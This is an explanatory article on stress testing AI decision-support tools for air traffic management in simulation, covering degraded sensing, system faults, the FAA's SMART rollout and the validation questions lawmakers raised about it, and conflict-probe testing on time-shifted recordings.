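# Stress Testing AI Decision-Support Systems in Simulation: Unexpected Traffic, Degraded Sensing and System Faults

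## What is tested, and what each kind of test can show

A decision-support system is software that predicts, warns or recommends while a person keeps the authority to act. Some warn air traffic controllers that two aircraft are converging, while others advise a pilot to climb or suggest which line a power-grid operator should switch. A stress test deliberately exposes such a system to conditions near or beyond the limits its designers planned for, to see how it fails. Engineers do most of this work in simulation because they can't close the routes into a busy airport or feed false aircraft positions to a working control room for a test. The methods are oldest and best documented in aviation.

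### Advice that works through a person

*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes the 0-to-5 automation scale used in European air traffic research. Up to level 2, the human operator has full authority. The software may propose a complete solution, but the operator approves it or comes up with another. Level 3 is no longer decision support, because the software selects and carries out solutions itself and the operator overrides the bad ones.

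The worked example is the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a prototype for the control tower at Alicante airport in Spain, which has a single runway. A machine-learning model predicts how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands. Conventional optimisation software then calculates the runway order for arrivals and departures. When an arrival comes in too fast, ISA proposes a new order, the changed entries blink on the controller's display, and a short reason appears beside them. There is no "accept" button, so the controller accepts the proposal by clearing aircraft in the new order and rejects it by clearing them in a different order. If the controller does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the screen.

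An error in ISA does not move an aircraft by itself. A wrong landing estimate matters if the controller follows the order based on it. A correct proposal can also have no effect if the controller is looking elsewhere or has stopped trusting the tool, and a broken data link can prevent a proposal from arriving.

Testers of warning systems count missed alerts, where the system fails to warn of a real conflict, and false alerts, where it warns of a conflict that would not have occurred. False alerts can lead people to ignore real ones. Edwards and Lee, in *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*, interviewed 12 retired Californian controllers, several of whom criticised the conflict alert, a conventional warning tool, when used in airspace full of climbing and descending traffic. One said that it went off constantly and that "you tend to tune it out". A tester who scores only the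 software's output would count a genuine alert as a success even if the controller ignored it.

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, lists over-trust and under-trust among the problems of assuring AI and says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. This question matters for the fallback, the procedure or simpler system that takes over when the decision-support system fails or someone switches it off. Often the fallback is the controller working unaided. Edwards and Lee point out that tools that reduce workload are usually used to let more traffic in. If the tool then fails with more aircraft in the air than a controller can handle alone, the fallback will not work.

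### The minimum of air traffic control

Air traffic organisations divide airspace into sectors, each run by one controller or a small team. The controller watches the aircraft on a radar display and gives pilots instructions by radio. Edwards and Lee described 20 aircraft in one sector as a moderate to high load. Traffic managers match the number of flights to what the sectors and runways can handle, mainly by delaying departures or changing routes.

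Controllers must keep aircraft at least a set distance apart, called the required separation. Common minimums are five nautical miles horizontally (three near airports) or 1,000 feet vertically, so an aircraft may pass directly over another if it is 1,000 feet higher. A conflict is a predicted or actual loss of this separation. (ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, uses the word more widely, to cover terrain, weather and vehicles on the ground as well.) Many conflicts are nowhere near being collisions. For example, two airliners four miles apart at the same height are in conflict if the minimum is five miles. To measure real danger, simulation studies use a much tighter threshold as a stand-in for collision. This is the near mid-air collision, conventionally an approach within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

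ICAO divides the management of conflicts into three layers, and in practice they correspond roughly to three time horizons:

- **Hours ahead**, traffic managers and planners shape routes and demand so that fewer conflicts arise. ICAO calls this strategic conflict management.
- **Minutes ahead**, in separation provision, the controller detects a conflict, chooses a solution, passes it to the pilot and checks that it works.
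- **Seconds ahead**, when separation has broken down, collision avoidance takes over, typically equipment on board that tells the pilot to climb or descend.

Wing, Lacher and colleagues (2025) still use these layers in the NASA paper *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*. They found no basis in current regulations for letting an aircraft's operator rely on automation as the means of separation.

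The horizon determines how much bad data a system can tolerate. A position report that is half a minute old matters little to a traffic manager planning the afternoon. But an airliner at 480 knots flies four nautical miles in that time, so a controller's display would be wrong by most of a five-mile separation. The layers also limit what developers may claim. Under ICAO's concept, collision avoidance systems do not count towards the calculated level of safety for separation, so the maker of a controller's warning tool cannot argue that onboard equipment will catch whatever the tool misses.

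### Three kinds of degraded condition

A degraded condition is a state in which inputs, equipment, people or surroundings are worse than those assumed for normal operation. There is no sharp line between degraded and normal conditions. Stroeve and colleagues' list of "varying conditions" ranges from ordinary sensor errors, transmission delays and human reaction times to system failures and extreme weather. Edwards and Lee group causes by whether they originate in technology, the environment or the human operator. For testing software, it is more useful to group degraded conditions by what reaches the software.

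With *unusual traffic*, the data are correct but the traffic pattern is unfamiliar. For example, when a thunderstorm closes the usual routes, pilots ask to deviate around it, and aircraft appear at places and heights where they rarely fly. Conventional software may perform badly because its rules assume that aircraft follow their planned routes. Software that learns from data is also limited by the examples it learned from. ISA's landing-time models learned from about 1,000 hours of training simulations specific to Alicante's approach patterns, which may include few arrivals that a storm has pushed off those patterns.

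*Degraded sensing* means the traffic picture is incomplete or wrong, as when a radar is lost or positions are off. One of the retired controllers described handling 17 or 18 flights on a night of bad weather. Maintenance staff took the radar out of service, leaving only raw returns and beacon targets on the display. The controller added three miles to the spacing between aircraft on approach and "just barely had the picture".

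A *system fault* is a failure in the equipment or software behind the display. For example, flight plans may arrive late or stop arriving, or callsigns may disappear and leave unlabelled dots. Backups protect against many of these faults, but not against a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts at once, such as a main system and its backup.

In each of the three, much depends on whether staff can tell that something is wrong. In an announced outage, the screen goes blank or an alarm sounds, and staff start the fallback. In silent degradation, the data look normal but are wrong, so the software keeps computing sensible answers from false positions, and nothing prompts the operator to stop relying on them. Edwards and Lee describe a related problem they call functional failure, in which a tool still runs but circumstances have made it useless.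 Their example is datalink, which sends instructions to the cockpit as text. The controllers expected to go back to voice in a thunderstorm, which meant losing the tool's help just when the storm raised their workload, with no obvious indicator of a failure.

The interviews also suggest that testing one fault at a time misses much of the danger. Edwards and Lee asked the controllers to imagine the same sector in normal conditions, with datalink lost, with a large thunderstorm, and with both together. The controllers regarded a single problem as part of the job but worried about smaller ones accumulating, and one thought the effect was closer to exponential than linear. They also said that sudden, unexpected events made the heaviest immediate demands. Twelve volunteers talking from memory cannot establish how often these situations occur, but their accounts are good grounds for including combinations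 of problems in a test plan.

### From recordings to live traffic

Testers can expose a decision-support system to unexpected traffic, degraded sensing and system faults in five main ways. Each keeps some of the real operation and replaces or omits the rest.

| Test | What stays real | What a model replaces, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Past traffic, including its sensor errors | Any response to the advice |
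| Fast-time simulation | Usually the software under test | Aircraft, sensors, controllers and pilots |
| Human-in-the-loop simulation | The software and the people using it | Aircraft, sensors and the consequences of a mistake |
| Shadow running | The software and live data | Any response to the advice |
| Limited live use | Everything, within set limits | Most of the dangerous conditions |

Replay is inexpensive and repeatable, and it suits fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting, delaying or cutting off an input or component to observe the response. However, the recording cannot react to the tool's advice. If the tool advises a turn in the second minute, the recorded aircraft still flies straight on, and the rest of the recording no longer matches what would have happened had the aircraft turned. Replay therefore works well for testing warnings and less well for testing a long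 chain of recommendations.

Fast-time simulation replaces people with models and often runs faster than real time. Here the traffic does respond, and a team can run far more cases than it could stage in a control room. Some teams draw the cases from an encounter model, a statistical model fitted to recorded flights that generates realistic close approaches between aircraft. Others build a digital twin, a simulation built from and checked against the operational data of one real system. Either way, the results depend on how the people are modelled. For example, if the model controller obeys every alert within five seconds, the simulation won't show any failures that come from distrust or distraction.

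In human-in-the-loop simulation, real operators use the system in real time, which limits how much can be tested. SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, describes an exercise for the Milan control centre with a tool that suggests solutions to conflicts and lets the controller issue one with a click. Controllers from Italy's four centres completed 11 runs of about an hour each, using historical traffic slightly modified to give medium density and complexity. About eleven hours of simulation can show whether controllers understand the suggestions and find them quick to use. They provide little evidence about performance in a storm at peak load, and a fault that occurs once in a thousand hours would probably not appear. Operators in a simulator may also be expecting trouble, which makes them quicker to spot it.

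Shadow running feeds a system live data and records its advice without letting anyone act on it. CORDIS's *Flight Information Exchange*, a project page in the European Commission's research database, distinguishes this from a live trial. The project concerns a conventional link for exchanging flight data between control centres, but the distinction also applies to advisory tools. In shadow mode, the centres process all the live radar, flight plan and weather data "without direct impact on air traffic". A live trial does affect traffic, so the safety and security work has to come first. Shadow running exposes a system to events that no modeller thought of, but testers have to wait for these, and for known hazards such as storms, to occur. As in replay, nobody follows the advice, so the test can't show any harm that following it would cause.

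Limited live use again tests the whole operation, but within bounds such as one site or certain hours. Testing continues after that. EASA wants authorities to ask how an operator will notice declining performance, unexpected behaviour and data drift, in which live inputs gradually move away from the data the software learned from. Updating the model can also change its behaviour, which may put earlier results in doubt.

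Projects do not always go through these tests in order. Stroeve and colleagues list one form of fast-time simulation as useful from step 2 to step 9 of the nine-step scale that engineers use to rate a technology's maturity. ISA, at step 5 to 6, has been through human-in-the-loop simulation but has not gone into operation at Alicante. The US Federal Aviation Administration had its SMART tool in live use before the test evidence was public.

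### What a result supports

Verification shows that a system meets its written specification, and validation shows that it does what its users need in its real setting. The conflict alert that controllers ignored met its specification but not their needs. Edwards and Lee note that the tool worked as designed, but that the design did not suit airspace where most aircraft are climbing or descending. More verification would not have found the problem. Verification is also harder for learning systems because, as EASA notes, written requirements may not fully describe behaviour that comes from training data.

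A stress test also differs from an estimate of how often a system fails. Testers choose stress cases because they are hard, so the share of failures among them is not a failure rate in service. The two are related by

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{failure} \mid c)$$

where $c$ runs over the possible conditions, sorted so that they do not overlap. A stress test gives information about the last factor, the chance of failure once a condition has arisen. How often the condition arises has to come from operational records or an encounter model. Take an invented tool that fails in 30 of 100 one-hour runs combining a storm with a late data feed. If that combination occurs in one operating hour in 10,000, it adds about three failures per 100,000 hours. If it occurs in one hour in 100, the same test result means three failures per 1,000 hours. For very rare accidents, the sheer amount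 of simulated traffic needed becomes a problem of its own.

All of this assumes that the simulator resembles the world closely enough. Simulator credibility is the documented grounds for trusting a simulator's results for one stated use, so evidence that a simulator predicts delays well does not justify trusting its results on near collisions. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025) devotes much of its space to validating models and stating how uncertain their results are. Guidance from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes the basic check, which is to compare the simulator's predictions with live results to see whether they agree closely enough "for the intended evaluation in the intended domain". It also calls for testers to assess the simulator's output across the whole range of conditions in which they plan to rely on it.

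That last demand is hard to meet for stress tests. A team can compare a simulated radar outage with records of real outages, if any were kept. But there may be no live record of a storm that coincides with a late data feed at peak traffic, and the team then has to justify the simulator by checking its parts separately.

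## The FAA's SMART tool: live use before the test evidence was public

In September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, began using an AI planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) on live traffic around Washington. Seven weeks later it extended the tool nationwide. The agency has published figures on the time and fuel saved, but in late November members of Congress were still asking it for evidence that it had validated the tool. Outsiders can't yet judge how SMART performs during a storm or with a broken data feed, though the FAA may have tested it thoroughly.

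### What SMART does

SMART is meant to deal with congestion before aircraft take off. FAA administrator Bedford (2026) told the Senate in May that the agency had historically responded to capacity shortages as they occurred and needed to plan further ahead. The Department of Transportation said in its contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), that the new software would spot delays and unused airspace days, weeks or even months in advance. SMART is part of a larger system that replaces the decades-old software the FAA's national command center uses to match flights to capacity.

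*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes how SMART's recommendations reach air traffic facilities. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, and identifies where congestion is likely to build. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and send scheduling recommendations to the command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to apply them. For instance, if the software forecasts that thunderstorms will close a route at four o'clock, the recommendation might be to send eight flights around the storm and hold five others at their gates.

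The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a tool that uses AI to predict traffic flows and "identify potential conflicts before they occur". These seem to be mostly scheduling conflicts, where too many flights need the same runway or airspace at once, rather than predicted losses of separation between two aircraft. The fact sheet does not specify what kind of AI the tool uses or how much of the software learns from data.

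### From contract to nationwide use

The Department of Transportation announced the 12-year, $875 million contract with Air Space Intelligence on 22 June 2026. SMART went live 91 days later, on 21 September, in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. That is quick, but the company already had software to build on. Its chief executive called the technology commercially proven and said that major airlines used it. This is some evidence that the software runs reliably, but weaker evidence that it can do the FAA's job, since an airline wants good routes for its own flights and the FAA has to balance everyone's.

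The early plans were cautious in at least one respect. Daleo reported in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that the first demonstration would concentrate on airspace at 24,000 feet and above, where aircraft cruise between airports. Lawmakers also understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any nationwide deployment. Ninety days from the launch would have ended on 20 December, but on 10 November, day 50, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en route centers, which control this cruising traffic. Extending early can be reasonable if the evaluators agreed beforehand what evidence would justify it. If the FAA had such a rule, it has not made it public.

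Members of Congress had been raising concerns since the launch. On 2 October, a conversation with Bedford was reported to have eased some of the worries of Don Beyer, a Democratic representative from Virginia (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). A week later, Beyer was among more than two dozen lawmakers who asked the FAA to pause SMART and answer their questions by 19 October (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). On 13 October, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the tool. They feared that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information" (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*).

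The FAA did not address the questions about testing and training when it announced the nationwide extension. Two dozen House Democrats wrote again on 24 November and set a deadline of 30 November. The FAA declined to comment on that letter and said it would respond directly to the lawmakers, according to *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. No reply had appeared in news coverage by early December, though the agency may have answered privately.

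### What the lawmakers asked, and what federal rules require

The Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published the letter of 9 October, which is the more detailed of the two on testing. Its signatories asked which AI models SMART uses, how the FAA validated their accuracy, and how well the tool performs, "including under severe weather, degraded data, or system outage conditions". Any stress test of such a tool would have to cover three similar kinds of degraded condition. An average accuracy figure would not show how the tool performs in them, because a forecast can be very good on 300 calm days and poor on the 20 stormy days when managers most need it.

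The lawmakers also asked whether an official had formally approved SMART for operational use, whether staff had completed and signed the agency's standard analysis of safety risks, and whether anyone had waived or shortened a review step to meet the September date. They asked what data the 90-day evaluation would collect, what would count as success, and who would judge it. Several sources had told them that frontline staff heard about the launch only days beforehand or not at all.

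In the November letter, the Democrats again raised validation and outages, asking what data the FAA had used to validate SMART and what backup arrangements would keep air traffic control reliable if the tool failed. They complained that they had received no "substantive information proving the system was properly validated".

The October letter also cited M-25-21, a memorandum on federal use of AI from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), dated 3 April 2025 according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025). The memorandum has a category called "high-impact" AI, which the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes as AI that needs heightened care because it could affect people's rights or safety. The lawmakers quoted one of the uses listed in the memorandum: "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit".

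Under M-25-21, an agency that uses high-impact AI must test it before deployment, document an assessment of its likely impact, monitor its performance continuously and give people a meaningful chance to intervene, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The lawmakers add independent review of the assessment and sufficient training for operators. The pre-deployment tests must simulate expected real-world outcomes, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. An agency could read "expected" narrowly and test only ordinary days, so compliance with M-25-21 would not by itself prove that SMART had been stress-tested. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that agencies had 365 days from the memorandum's issue to document that they follow these practices. That period ended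 in April 2026, before the FAA awarded the SMART contract.

The memorandum's wording makes it difficult for the FAA to argue that SMART is a planning tool and not a "traffic control system". Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* quotes the wording, which includes risks from AI that agencies use to "inform, influence, decide, or execute" a decision, and SMART exists to inform decisions. If the Department of Transportation concluded that SMART is not high-impact, the lawmakers want to see the written determination. If the department waived one of the practices, it has to disclose the waiver publicly.

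Calling SMART a pilot project might also affect which requirements apply. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) describes a pilot as a use that an agency has deployed "in a limited test or pilot capacity", and refers agencies to part of M-25-21 for more on pilots. The Washington launch fits that description fairly well, but use across all 22 en route centers does not, unless the FAA limits it in some other way.

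### What 180 rerouted flights measure

The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights between 21 September and its announcement of 10 November, and reports average savings of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is about 30 hours and 14,400 gallons in total, from three or four rerouted flights a day. These figures are modest but believable, and they suggest that specialists and managers found at least some of the recommendations worth using.

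The figures measure efficiency on flights where somebody followed the advice, and even that is hard to interpret without knowing what the FAA compared those flights with. The saving might be the difference between the original flight plan and the actual flight, or between two computer estimates. A route that is shorter on paper may not have been available on the day. It also matters whether other flights lost time. Moving one aircraft into a quiet sector can save it ten minutes without delaying others, but moving ten there may delay the traffic already using the sector.

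The results omit the total number of recommendations SMART made, the number people rejected, and the number that were wrong. They also lack a breakdown by weather and a measure of how busy the sectors were. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a problem, the true problem rate could statistically still be as high as one in 60. All the reroutes took place in autumn, outside Washington's main thunderstorm season. The figures support continuing a trial, but they provide very little evidence about the conditions the lawmakers asked about.

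### Whether a planning tool can cause harm

The FAA defends SMART by saying that it does not control aircraft. It calls the tool a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Sean Duffy, the Transportation Secretary, has called it essentially "dumb AI". *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reported that when a telecommunications failure stopped departures nationwide on 13 November, the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because it doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

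This is a good argument against the most alarming scenarios. SMART cannot turn an aircraft, and a bad recommendation has to get past the specialists, the command center and the local managers before it changes anything. They usually have hours to notice the mistake. If nobody does, the most likely result is a needless delay or a longer route, and a controller with a radar display still separates the aircraft that arrive. Hallucination may also be the wrong concern, because the word usually describes invented statements from systems that generate text. If SMART is mainly a forecasting system, as Duffy's description suggests, it is more likely to make forecasting errors, such as predicting 15 aircraft in a sector when 22 arrive.

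But that ordinary failure in a planning tool can also reduce safety. If the forecast for a sector is too low, planners may let in more traffic than its controller can handle. The controller is still responsible for separation, but has less time for each aircraft and less margin to recover from unexpected events. Storms make the overload worse because pilots deviate into neighbouring sectors that may already be full.

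The FAA also intends to use the tool to fit in more flights. Bedford told senators that SMART, together with a new computer system for controllers, would help them to "safely increase airspace capacity", and the FAA lists room for new airlines, cargo operators and air taxis among the benefits. More accurate forecasts do justify fuller sectors. The trouble is that the extra traffic then depends on the forecasts staying accurate. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, the chance of overloading a sector is

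$$P(\text{overload}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{C - F}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of aircraft the controller can handle, $F$ is the forecast number that planners allow, $\sigma$ is the typical forecast error (its standard deviation), and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$.

In an invented example, a sector's controller can handle 20 aircraft. With an old tool whose typical error is 3 aircraft, planners who allow a forecast of 14 will overload the sector in about 2.3% of busy periods. A new tool halves the error to 1.5, so planners can allow 17 at the same risk. If a weather feed then goes stale without anyone noticing, the error returns to 3 while the planners continue to allow 17. The risk of overload rises to about 16%, seven times what it was. The new tool is now only as accurate as the old one, but the planners no longer have the margin that covered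 such errors. If an alarm had alerted them to the fault, they could have gone back to 14, at least for flights that had not yet departed.

The human checks offer less protection against this than one might expect from having several of them. One purpose of SMART is to give airlines and the FAA a single shared picture to plan from, instead of different data sources. That should end many pointless disagreements, but it also means that a specialist, the command center and a local manager may all rely on the same wrong forecast, so their approvals may not be independent. The lawmakers also raised over-reliance, citing decades of research on people's tendency to trust automated recommendations too much, particularly when overworked.

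A check also works only if staff feel free to say no. In a Senate Commerce Committee (2026) hearing, a senator described a whistleblower's account about an older, conventional tool for spacing out arrivals at Potomac TRACON, the radar facility for approaches to Washington's airports. According to the whistleblower, FAA leaders told controllers to use the tool at all times, even when the controllers judged it unsafe because of bad weather or complex traffic, and removed one objector from their duties. The November letter cites reports of possible retaliation against employees who questioned the speed of the SMART rollout. These are allegations, and the first is not about SMART, but they concern the same agency and partly the same airspace. An evaluation that relies on human vetoes should check that people use them.

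The FAA is right that SMART needs less evidence than software that separates aircraft. But SMART still needs evidence about sector overloads, and the savings in time and fuel don't provide it.

### Shadow running: testing without touching traffic

Shadow running suits a tool like SMART because its forecasts can be checked within hours. The testers first set a baseline by recording delays, reroutes, the number of aircraft in each sector and how often a sector exceeds its limit, for several months before anyone sees the new tool's output. They sort the results by weather, because otherwise a calm autumn after a stormy summer would look like an improvement. They should also keep the old forecasting software running alongside the new tool, so that the two can be compared on the same days.

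The new tool then receives live data. The testers save every forecast and recommendation with its time, the software version and a copy of the inputs, and compare the predicted number of aircraft in each sector with the number that arrived. This comparison can mislead because managers are working on the same traffic. If the tool predicts 24 aircraft and managers, using their existing methods, delay enough flights to reduce the number to 18, a correct warning is counted as an error of six. Testers can score such cases separately, or use fast-time simulation to estimate what would have happened without the delays.

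Shadow running also lets testers inject faults using live traffic data without putting that traffic at risk. They run two copies of the tool. One gets the normal data, while the other gets its weather feed 30 minutes late, loses 20 of its 200 data streams, or both. The testers measure how far the two sets of recommendations diverge and whether the second copy warns its users that its inputs are stale. A large divergence with no warning is the dangerous result. This would answer much of the lawmakers' question about degraded data. Testing outages also requires people, so the testers switch the tool off during a rehearsal and time how long staff take to notice and return to the old procedure.

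### Staged release: letting people act on the advice

After shadow running, the testers let a few managers use the advice. At this stage the evaluators need to record every recommendation, who accepted or rejected it, and why. For SMART, the log has to cover all three decision points. If the specialists in Washington discard the worst recommendations before they reach the command center, records from local facilities alone will make the software look better than it is.

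The log makes it possible to count recommendations that were wrong but that nobody followed. Evaluators first define "wrong", for example as advice that would have pushed a sector over its limit or caused more delay than it removed. For advice that people followed, they can examine what happened. For rejected advice there is no outcome, so they draw a random sample, simulate the day as if managers had followed it, and have experienced traffic managers review the result. The reviewers should not know which recommendations their colleagues rejected, so the evaluators mix in some that they accepted. Invented figures for 1,000 recommendations show why the extra work matters:

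| Decision | Recommendations | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 800 | 8 |
| Rejected | 200 | about 80 (20 in a sample of 50) |
| All | 1,000 | about 88 |

Counting only the recommendations that staff followed gives an error rate of 1%. The rate for all the software's recommendations is nearly 9%, and staff caught about ten of every eleven errors. These estimates are rough because they rely on a sample of 50, and the true number of wrong recommendations among those rejected could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 110. If staff came to trust the tool and approved everything, the number of wrong recommendations affecting traffic would rise from 8 to about 88 per 1,000 with no change in the software. The same review finds around 120 good recommendations that staff rejected, which may point to too little trust. Evaluators must also look for overloads that the tool never flagged, because the log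 contains no recommendations for them.

The FAA could have added SMART to the 22 centers four or five at a time, in random order, several weeks apart. At each stage, evaluators could have compared the centers using SMART with those still waiting for it in the same season. Extending the tool to all of them at once removed that comparison. A fixed 90-day stage starting in late September could also pass with almost no thunderstorms, so it makes more sense to end each stage after a set amount of exposure, such as 20 days of severe weather and several rehearsed outages.

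Before the first stage begins, the evaluators write down what would make them suspend use and what would justify moving to the next stage, possibly early. They might suspend use if advice that managers followed puts any sector more than three aircraft over its limit, if forecast errors double in bad weather, or if the tool runs on stale data for ten minutes without a warning. They set these thresholds in advance because a bad week can nearly always be explained afterwards, and people who have announced a launch date have a reason to accept the explanation. The rules should name someone outside the project who can halt the release, and the old procedure has to stay staffed and practised for as long as a halt is possible.

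## Conflict warnings for controllers: testing on altered recordings of real traffic

Forecasts from a planning tool like SMART are easy to check because sectors fill up every day. A tool that warns controllers about conflicts between individual pairs of aircraft is harder to test, because controllers keep traffic apart so reliably that a day's recording contains almost no conflicts. Software that never issued a warning would score almost perfectly on it. FAA engineers therefore altered the recordings. The tools they tested are conventional software, but most of the method would also work for a system that learns from data.

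### What a conflict probe does

A conflict probe predicts the paths of aircraft and warns the controller if two will come too close or one will enter restricted airspace. In *Methodology for Evaluating and Regression Testing a Conflict Probe*, Paglione, Oaks and Ryan describe tactical probes, which look one to three minutes ahead, and strategic probes, which look up to 20 minutes ahead. The conflict alert that retired Californian controllers learned to tune out is a tactical tool that assumes each aircraft will keep its current speed and heading.

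Over 20 minutes an airliner may turn, climb or start its descent, so a strategic probe also needs the flight plan, the controller's clearances, a wind forecast and performance data for each aircraft type. It uses these to compute each aircraft's trajectory, meaning its predicted position and height at each moment ahead, and compares the trajectories of every pair of aircraft. If radar shows an aircraft deviating from its trajectory, or the controller enters a new route, the probe computes a new trajectory and may withdraw its warning.

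*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes how the FAA's strategic probe displayed its warnings at the time. The screen of the sector team's second controller showed a coloured number beside the flight, red for a predicted loss of separation and yellow when the safety margins around two predicted paths overlapped. A controller working the sector alone would look at that screen very little, if at all.

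### Making recorded flights meet

Besides containing too few conflicts, recordings can make a correct warning look false. As with traffic forecasts, this happens when somebody acts in time to prevent what the warning predicted. Vivona, Paglione and colleagues point out in *Definition and Demonstration of a Methodology for Validating Aircraft Trajectory Predictors* that testers could measure false alerts properly only if the aircraft flew on without intervention, which no controller would allow.

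The FAA used time shifting to address this. Oaks and Paglione explain in *Generation of Realistic Air Traffic Scenarios Using a Genetic Algorithm* that the testers add a fixed amount of time to everything in one flight's record, including its flight plan, clearances and radar positions. The aircraft then follows the same path a few minutes earlier or later and meets aircraft that it never met in reality.

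Take two aircraft at the same height whose routes cross at right angles. Each flies 8 nautical miles a minute, and the second reaches the crossing point $T$ minutes after the first. When the first aircraft is $t$ minutes past that point, it is $8t$ miles beyond it and the second has $8(T-t)$ miles to go. The distance between them is

$$d(t) = 8\sqrt{t^2 + (T-t)^2}$$

which is smallest at $t = T/2$, where

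$$d_{\min} = \frac{8T}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If the aircraft crossed three minutes apart, they were never closer than 17 miles. Shifting the second flight 2.5 minutes earlier cuts the gap to half a minute. The aircraft then pass 2.8 miles apart, inside the five-mile minimum, so the probe should warn.

Both aircraft still follow paths that pilots flew in real winds, and the data still contain the actual radar errors and message delays. Synthetic encounters, which researchers use to test collision avoidance, have to model all of these.

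The main thing missing from these tests is the controller's reaction. Aircraft in a replay fly the same paths whether or not the system gives a warning. This makes it possible to score the warnings, but the tests can't show whether a controller would have believed a warning or chosen a good solution. Studying that requires a simulator whose traffic responds to instructions, such as the digital twin of UK airspace in Project Bluebird.

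Controllers' past interventions also stay in the tracks. If a controller turned a flight to avoid a third aircraft, the flight still turns, even if the third aircraft is now somewhere else. Julião (2022), in *Aircraft conflict detection methods*, used three hours of European traffic to measure how much of the controllers' influence shifting removes. Among pairs that came within 25 miles, 22% would have passed within five miles horizontally if all flights had followed their filed plans, against 14% in the recordings. The best set of shifts raised the share to 19%. But shifting did not restore the share of encounters between two level aircraft, presumably because it cannot turn a climb into level flight. That share was 42% in the filed plans, 25% in the recordings and 24% after shifting.

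Julião also kept each time shift below an hour, citing an earlier FAA warning that longer shifts can degrade the probe's predictions. This is probably because the track of a flight moved by three hours reflects winds that are missing from the forecast for its new time.

The choice of shifts also determines how hard the test is. Paglione and colleagues note that a head-on collision course between two cruising aircraft is much easier to predict than a slight breach of the separation minimum by a climbing aircraft and a descending one flying in nearly the same direction. Random shifts leave the mix of conflicts to chance, so Oaks and Paglione used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It scores many sets of shifts by how closely their conflicts match a chosen mix of angles, distances and climbs, then combines and randomly alters the best sets to produce the next generation.

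### Scoring the warnings

A warning has to arrive early enough to act on. Paglione and colleagues count a missed alert if the probe gives no warning before a conflict or gives less than a set minimum warning time, which ranges from one to five minutes depending on the probe. They excuse a late warning when the probe had no chance to give it in time, for instance if the controller cleared an aircraft to descend only two minutes before the conflict began. Rein and colleagues report that hardly any conflicts went entirely undetected in later tests on shifted Washington traffic, so nearly all the "missed" alerts were late.

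Testers usually also count a warning as false if the probe withdraws it before the conflict starts, which can be harsh. One shifted pair in Paglione and colleagues' tests lost separation at 14:27. The probe first warned about the pair at 14:10 and withdrew the warning after four seconds, then warned again for two and a half minutes. A third warning disappeared when a controller's clearance changed the situation. The last warning came two minutes before the conflict and stayed. The testers recorded two false alerts and one valid one, though a controller might have found the early warnings useful.

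Testers measure warning time from the start of the valid warning to the loss of separation. They also check the trajectories by comparing each predicted position with the aircraft's actual position 5, 10 or 20 minutes later. They sort these errors by look-ahead time because small errors grow over time. In the crossing example, the aircraft pass 30 seconds apart, and 53 seconds would have kept them five miles apart. If a probe predicts that the second aircraft will arrive 23 seconds later than it does, it will therefore miss the conflict. An error of about 9 knots in the forecast wind can cause a timing error of that size over 20 minutes.

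Because predictions are uncertain, designers have to decide how close a predicted pass must be before the probe warns. Suppose the predicted closest distance is typically wrong by three miles (the standard deviation of a bell curve). These invented figures compare a real conflict, in which the aircraft will pass four miles apart, with a harmless pass at eight miles:

| Probe warns if predicted distance is below | Chance of missing the conflict | Chance of a false alert |
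|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | 37% | 16% |
| 7 miles | 16% | 37% |
| 9 miles | 5% | 63% |

Moving the threshold makes one error less likely but the other more likely. Better prediction reduces both. With a typical prediction error of 1.5 miles and a threshold of six miles, the chance of each falls to 9%.

Look-ahead time involves a similar trade-off. In *Conflict Detection Performance Analysis for Function Allocation Using Time-Shifted Recorded Traffic Data*, Guerreiro, Butler and colleagues time-shifted a day of recorded US traffic from March 2013 to create 15,574 losses of separation. Their detector was much simpler than an operational probe, since it had no flight plans and assumed each aircraft would continue in a straight line.

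| Look-ahead time | Share of alerts that were false | Conflicts never detected | Average notice, if detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 15% | 14% | 30 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 48% | 7% | 2.5 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 74% | 6% | 4.8 minutes |

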